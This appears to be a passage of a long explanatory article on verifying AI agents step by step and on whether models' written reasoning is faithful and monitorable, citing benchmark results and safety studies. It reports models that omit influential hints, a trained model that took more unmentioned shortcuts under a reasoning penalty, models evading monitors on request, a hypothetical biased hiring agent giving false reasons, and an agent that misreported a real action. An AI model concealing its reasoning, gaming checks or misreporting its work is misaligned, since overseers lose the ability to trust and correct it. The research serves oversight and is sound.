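| Three finished runs | The agent's own model | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
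| Every step | The agent's own model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step | Small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps | Small model, untrained | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps | Small model, trained | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Three finished runs | A perfect one | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

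The trained verifier triggered requests for alternatives on 3.4% of MiniMax's steps and 3.6% of DeepSeek's. With MiniMax, it raised the share of solved tasks by 1.73 percentage points, or about nine tasks. Results without a verifier varied by 1.40 points, or seven tasks, so luck could explain much of the gain. The gain of 1.67 points with DeepSeek makes luck a less likely explanation. All four versions of the small verifier that Zou and colleagues tested also improved on the unchecked agent with both models. However, each model's four results share one baseline, and a baseline that was low by chance would inflate all four gains, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

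The cost figures favour the small verifier too. Zou and colleagues count its running cost as zero because it is small and runs on their own machines, even though it scores every action the agent proposes, not only the 3.4% that lead to a comparison. They also chose its threshold for MiniMax using 202 of the same 500 tasks, but did not tune it separately for DeepSeek, so the DeepSeek result is a cleaner test.

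With DeepSeek, choosing among finished runs worked as well as selective checking but cost almost four times as much. With MiniMax, it gained only 0.4 points. A perfect verifier would have gained 6.7 points, as the bottom row of the table shows, because at least one of MiniMax's three runs was right on 82.2% of the tasks.

Even the perfect verifier falls far short of the 100% in the calculation. If MiniMax's failures were independent and all the tasks equally hard, 98.5% of tasks would have at least one success in three runs. The actual figure is much lower because errors can repeat across whole runs as well as single steps, and the agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time.

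A perfect final check would still be the best option here. An agent that could run the hidden tests could stop at its first success, averaging just under 1.5 runs per task. It would solve 82.2% of the tasks, well ahead of any step check in the experiment, for about 1.5 times the ordinary cost if all runs cost the same. However, programmers rarely have tests this good before the work is finished, and weaker tests would let some wrong patches through.

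### Why checking every step helped so little

In the calculation, a false alarm only made the agent try again. A verifier that chooses between actions can do more harm because it may replace a good action with a worse one. If it compares actions at every step, it has many chances to make this mistake.

Zou and colleagues varied how often one version of their trained verifier intervened on the 202 tasks. The agent solved 68.5% of the tasks with no verifier, 72.3% when the verifier intervened on about 0.5% of steps, and 67.2% when it intervened on every step. They suggest that training didn't prepare the verifier for the choices it faced, because it learned from clearly different actions by weak and strong models, while the alternatives one agent proposes may differ only subtly.

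Checking every step is expensive mainly because the agent's history is long and the model has to read it each time. Suppose an ordinary run costs 5 units, 4 for reading and 1 for writing, and rereading recent text costs a fifth of the normal price. Proposing three actions at every step raises the reading cost to 5.6 and the writing cost to 3. Having the same model judge the actions might add 4 for reading and 2 for writing. The total is then 14.6, almost three times the ordinary cost.

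Better actions can offset some of this by making a run shorter. In the example, the run would have to be 66% shorter to offset all of it. When the agents' own models checked every step, MiniMax's runs became 17% shorter and DeepSeek's 19%.

The timing of checks also seems to matter. In an earlier trial, Zou and colleagues had MiniMax compare its own actions only in certain phases of the work. When it checked only the closing phase, in which it tidies up and submits its patch, the agent solved 76.6% of the tasks while checking 4% of the steps. When it checked every fifth step, it solved 75.0% while checking 21% of the steps. Each figure comes from a single run through the benchmark, and the difference is only eight tasks, so the result is suggestive at most.

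In one task, an agent had to fix a program that misread certain units of measurement. In four runs, it found the same fix, regenerated a file that the fix depended on, and saw its own checks pass. In two of those runs, it then deleted the regenerated file while tidying up, and the patch it submitted failed. Either a check on the deletion step or a final test of the submitted patch could have caught the mistake.

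Telling the agent about the verifier clearly hurt its performance. When MiniMax was told that a verifier would choose among its actions, and was instructed to propose varied alternatives, it solved only about 70% of the tasks. Its runs became shorter, but the way it moved from exploring the code to fixing it also changed. Having to propose alternatives apparently disrupted its work.

It can also be hard to say which action is best. In an example from the training data, an agent had reproduced a bug in how a program recognised different kinds of code repository. It could then rewrite the file in one of two ways or run more tests. Three versions of the scoring model's instructions led to three different choices. Zou and colleagues prefer the third choice, reproducing the bug again, because one rewrite would have left a related fault in place and the other would have made the program reject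 some valid addresses. Under the other two versions, this action scored 0.21 and 0.22 out of 1 because it repeated a test the agent had already done. A step in mathematics is usually right or wrong, but an agent's next action is often only better or worse than another, and a small verifier trained on such scores learns their inconsistencies.

### Choosing among actions or among finished runs

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report larger gains from step checks. They used a general model as the verifier, without training it for the task, and changed how its score is calculated. An ordinary model judge gives only its most likely score, so if it puts a 60% probability on 5 and 40% on 4, it gives 5. The new method gives the probability-weighted average, 4.6, so it can separate two runs that would get the same score from an ordinary judge.

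In one example, two runs of the same agent tried to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the outputs. The other gave up waiting and got its reference output from an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. An ordinary judge, scoring from 1 to 5, gave both runs the same score in 88 of 100 trials. The verifier, which averaged scores on a 20-point scale, ranked the right run higher in 77 trials and the wrong run higher in 23.

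Asking the verifier several times and averaging the results also helps. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the verifier picked the right run over a wrong one 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. The gains shrink with more evaluations because repeated evaluations by the same model tend to share biases.

For step checks, an agent proposed up to nine actions at each step and the verifier chose one. Increasing the number of proposals from one to nine raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. The extra tau-bench successes may include runs that broke a rule along the way. With nine proposals, the agent also has to write nine times as many actions per step, and the verifier has to compare them.

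Kwok and colleagues used the same scoring method to choose among finished runs:

| Benchmark | Runs to choose from | Average single run | Chosen run | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | One each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | Five by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% | Not given here |

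Gains on some other benchmarks were larger. Choosing among finished solutions raised success from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a smaller set of coding tasks, and from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME mathematics problems.

The 7-point gain from choosing actions on tau-bench and the 3.4-point gain from choosing runs on Terminal-Bench V2 don't show which method works better. The agents in the step-check tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, failed about half of their tasks. GPT-5.5, the agent in the run-selection test, failed only 17%, so it had far less room to improve. Generating nine candidate actions at every step also takes a different amount of compute than generating five complete runs. A fair comparison would give both methods the same agent, tasks and compute budget.

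The experiment by Zou and colleagues comes closer, because it holds the agent and tasks constant and reports the costs. It used LLM-as-a-Verifier to choose among finished runs, but the verifier was the agent's own model, which had also produced all three runs. Kwok and colleagues instead used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge runs by three different models. The different verifier and more varied candidates may explain why Kwok and colleagues gained 2.1 points on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 0.4 for MiniMax. Their gain was only 1.4 points over the best of the three models, which solved 76.8% alone.

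The verifier here reads the whole trajectory when choosing among finished runs, so it checks the steps as well as the output. In the database example, both runs ended with a comparison that seemed to pass, but the steps revealed that one comparison was unsound, which the output alone did not show.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking result for step checks comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model.

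MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for each move, with a prompt that includes the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one reply has come up three more times than any other. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these are often signs of faulty reasoning.

The vote takes the place of a separate verifier. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right reply wins with probability

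pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If one reply in a thousand is wrong, relying on a single reply per move would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in a million moves. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move would give about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without error, and requiring a three-vote lead would raise that to about 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the number of steps.

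The formula gives an equally good result for the 50-step task. If each step is right 98% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the success rate from 36% to 98%, using about 104 step attempts. The imperfect final check reached only 74% with about the same number of attempts.

These figures again assume independent mistakes. In MAKER's run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if mistakes were independent, particularly when the system tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. Discarding suspect replies reduced these shared errors, which Meyerson and colleagues consider its main benefit. They warn that even one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

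### Beyond the Towers of Hanoi

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Each move has one right answer, so the system can count identical replies as votes, whereas two good patches or emails will rarely be identical. The prompt also supplied the strategy, and the moves are all about equally hard. A short program could solve the whole puzzle or check each move without a model. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan reliably, and they leave open whether important real problems can be divided into such small steps.

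Step-by-step voting has trouble even with a similar puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. With *n* pieces on each side, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy here too and required a lead of three votes.

With GPT-5.2, voting solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces a side and 96% of the time with 16, but never with 15. The version with 15 a side takes only 255 moves, compared with the million in MAKER's run. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and tended to make the same error.

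Voting lowers accuracy on moves where the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong replies all agree, the right move wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead. The average error rate does not reveal this problem, because a few very hard moves barely change the average across hundreds of easy ones.

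Pushkin and Abbé propose a form of selective checking. Their system collects several votes on the next move and makes the move if the votes all agree. If they differ, the model works out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes again using these longer solutions, because a move that looks right in isolation may cause an obvious problem a few moves later.

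| Pieces on each side (o4-mini) | Voting on single moves | Looking ahead when votes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 76% |

Disagreement between votes identifies doubtful steps with little computation, but it misses errors the model makes consistently. If every vote is for the same bad move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

However, a different model might disagree. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves largely differed between models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with agents that use websites, by locating the point where failed runs of a task diverged from successful ones. Most agents usually went wrong by opening the wrong item, but some often returned to searching instead, and one often applied the wrong filter. These differences are a reason to have one model check another,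 although they don't show how often the second model would notice the mistake.

Voting on each step also won't repair a bad plan. In an example from *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a system had to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, a Scottish earl. A larger model divided the question correctly into finding his father and then his father's mother. A small model's first step was to find Hugh's own mother. The same model looked up the answers in both cases and did so correctly, so more votes on each answer would only have confirmed the wrong line of the family.

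## Do the steps a model writes down show how it reached its answer?

"Process" can mean the steps a model writes down, the actions it takes, or the computation that produces its answer. A verifier can read the steps and record the actions, but neither is the computation. Suppose a company's agent for sorting job applications writes that an applicant lacks a required driving licence, then calls a tool that moves the application to the rejected folder. An internal computation produced both the sentence and the tool call, and the applicant's age might have influenced it more than the missing licence did.

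A company can read the text a model writes and log its tool calls, but it can't read the computation directly. Researchers therefore have to infer from the model's behaviour how faithful its visible reasoning is, meaning how well it reflects what produced the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026) note in *RFEval* that a truly faithful account would require interpreting things like the values of all the model's internal activations, which people cannot make sense of.

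### Justification and explanation

A justification gives grounds for accepting a conclusion, while an explanation describes how someone reached it. A valid proof justifies its conclusion however its author found it. If a model remembers that 16/64 is 1/4 and then writes out the division by 16, the working is sound, even though the model didn't use it to get the answer. This is why Lean's kernel can accept a proof without any information about where it came from.

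The job application is different. If the applicant has no licence and the job requires one, the stated reason justifies the rejection. But if the company wants to know whether the agent treats older people unfairly, the stated reason is useful evidence only if it is the agent's real reason. An agent that rejected older applicants because of their age and then looked for a defect in each application would write the same sentence. It might also accept a younger applicant who had no licence.

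Many uses of process verification only need justifications:

| Use | Does the reasoning have to be faithful? |
|---|---|
| Checking a proof or recomputing a sum | No, because the steps support the conclusion by themselves |
| Choosing the best of several written solutions | No, if the user wants a sound solution |
| Authorising a tool call | No, because the check examines the call and not the reason for it |
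| Training a model to reason better | Partly, because the model may learn to write better steps without relying on them |
| Finding the cause of a mistake | Yes, if the written reasoning is the main evidence |
| Predicting how the model will act in other cases | Yes, if the prediction rests on its stated reasons |
| Detecting bias or an intention to cheat | Yes, if the written reasoning is the main evidence |

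### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

One way to test faithfulness is to alter a model's reasoning and see what happens to its answer. In RFEval, which Han and colleagues released in February 2026, a model first answers a question normally. It then gets the same question with flawed reasoning already in place, as if the model had written it, and continues from there.

For example, the question might be whether 91 is a prime number. On its own, the model writes that 91 = 7 × 13 and answers no. The planted reasoning is that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and is therefore prime. If the model follows this reasoning and answers yes, the written steps evidently affect its answer. If it keeps writing that 91 is prime but then answers no without explaining why, the answer must have come from something other than the written steps.

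RFEval counts a model as faithful on a question only if it meets two conditions. The first, stance consistency, requires the reasoning, any explanation and the answer to support the same conclusion, unless the model explicitly identifies the flaw that made it change its conclusion. This must hold both with and without the planted reasoning. The second, causal influence, requires the planted reasoning to change the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer. The test includes only cases in which the planted reasoning contradicts the model's normal conclusion, since otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

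OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning. Han and colleagues removed 1,313 of 8,499 items for not meeting their criteria. The remaining 7,186 covered programming, mathematics, logic, tables, medical texts, law and reviews of scientific papers. They also used o3 to identify which conclusion each piece of text supported, and its classifications closely matched people's, with an F1 of 0.95.

The 12 open models tested were unfaithful in 49.7% of outputs, mostly because the outputs were inconsistent. The problem was worst in mathematics and programming and less common in law and paper reviews. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. After a model had learned by imitation, further training that rewarded right answers could make it less faithful, even when its accuracy did not drop.

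After controlling for the model and the task, Han and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy and faithfulness was weak and not statistically significant. Checking outputs can therefore show that a model is often right, but it gives little indication of whether the model's written reasons are the real ones.

The test deliberately puts errors into the reasoning, so the 49.7% figure does not mean that half of all everyday answers come with misleading reasons. The definition of causal influence is also debatable. Suppose the model spots the planted mistake, writes that it had forgotten to try 7, and answers that 91 is not prime. Most users would be pleased, but on a literal reading of the formula this counts as unfaithful, because the model's conclusion and answer are the same as in the normal run. Such cases can't account for most of the failures, since most involved inconsistency.

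The main results also leave out the leading commercial models, whose developers often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, the models tended to treat it as something the user had written.

### Adding a hint to see whether the model mentions it

A model can pass RFEval and still leave an important factor out of its written reasoning. If planted reasoning changes the answer, the text has some influence on the answer, but a factor that the model never mentions might also influence it.

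Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. It did this by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If a model chose one option without the hint and switched to the hinted option with it, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on tasks in which following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings their written reasoning mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

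Those models are now old, but researchers still use hints. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six tests from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) to 12 models. In each test, a second model reads the first model's reasoning but not its final answer, and has to predict something about the first model's behaviour. One test adds hints to difficult science questions. Another includes stored information about the user that could sway the first model's advice. In a third, the second model has to predict which theorems the first model applied to a mathematics problem.

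These tests measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the available evidence. A monitor may still spot a problem from an incomplete explanation, or miss one because it misreads a faithful explanation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm.

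### Solving problems without writing anything down

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

The institute measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best model tested earlier had reached about six minutes.

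*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar estimate for a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set, which left little basis for a precise figure. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

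Part of the cause is ordinary progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this at OpenAI. They found that models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Developers want lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable, so they may unintentionally make models harder to monitor.

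draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this link and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers of the model several times. This lets a model do more work before it writes anything.

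Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. However, they call both of their measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its working may still do so in ordinary use, and that working may be faithful.

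### Training that changes what the model writes

Training can also make visible reasoning less informative if it rewards or penalises the text itself. Google measured this effect in an existing training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on that model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report.

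During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used words associated with them, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not carry over to other models. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor reading its reasoning could have caught many of them.

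Grading written reasoning during training doesn't always do so much damage. OpenAI once did it by mistake and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

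Training might also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. With models that didn't have this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

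This is encouraging, but reasoning can predict an answer well without having produced it. The job-sorting agent could learn to mention the missing licence whenever it was about to reject someone. Its text would then predict rejections perfectly, even though the agent was still deciding by the applicant's age.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Hint tests may make visible reasoning look less useful than it is, because following a hint takes so little work that a model can do it without writing anything about it. On harder tasks, the model may need the written steps to reach its answer.

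Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares written reasoning to scratch paper. A person multiplying large numbers in their head soon loses track of the digits, but they can write down an intermediate result and work from it. A language model can also do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single pass, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. If a task is too hard to do without writing down steps, some of the reasoning that produces the answer must appear in the text.

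*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It also suggests that a developer could replace a large model that writes little reasoning with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it would use more computation.

OpenAI also reported, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, that it had seen no evidence of the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It took this to suggest that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are consistent with this. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they still have difficulty doing so consistently when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

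The weakness of the argument is that what counts as "too hard" changes as models improve. Without written working, earlier models could not solve a problem that takes a student 20 minutes, but GPT-6 Astra may be able to. Length has also become a less reliable sign of how much the reasoning reveals. The Stack quotes the Astra model card as reporting "significantly lower" monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so Astra's reasoning can reveal less even when it is just as long.

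A model that has to write down its steps can still leave out what influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process, such as whether a model used a certain theorem, from questions about influence, such as why it gave a certain answer. Suppose the job-sorting agent has to score 200 applications on ten criteria and rank the totals. It probably has to write the scores down, so a verifier can see how it reached the ranking. But taking a point off each older applicant's "communication" score requires no extra working, so the agent could leave this bias out of its written steps without making the task any harder.

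### Why records of actions are firmer evidence

A log of actions avoids much of this difficulty because the software that runs the tools can write it, so the model doesn't control how its calls are recorded. In the gym case, a log would show that the agent had sent the cancellation, even though the agent called it a test.

Reviewers can also use logs to catch false accounts, such as a claim to have confirmed a customer's eligibility when the agent never looked it up. They don't need to know whether the agent lied, made a mistake or lost track of what it had done.

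However, a log doesn't show why an agent chose one permitted action over another. A fair rejection and a biased one look the same in the job-sorting agent's record. To look for bias without trusting the agent's stated reasons, the company could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If the agent rejects the older applicants more often, age is affecting the result. This method uses the same logic as a hint test, but it finds only the influences that someone thought to vary.

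Logs can also reveal a problem later than written reasoning does. An agent may write that it intends to delete some files several steps before it tries to, while the log contains nothing unusual until the attempt. A check on each tool call can still block the deletion, but only if a rule covers it or the monitor recognises the danger from the call itself.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the UK AI Security Institute's findings, describes monitors that examine an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The researchers found that recent models could avoid monitoring more often than earlier ones when told to try, though many attempts still failed. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, also saw no good substitute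 for it when the company released GPT-6 Astra.

Written reasoning is especially useful after something goes wrong. If an agent deletes a customer's file, it may have mistaken the file for a temporary copy, followed an instruction hidden in an email, or tried to cover up an earlier error. The log entry for the deletion is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. An investigator can treat the agent's written reasons as leads and test them, for example by checking whether the agent opened an email containing such an instruction, or by running the task again without that email.
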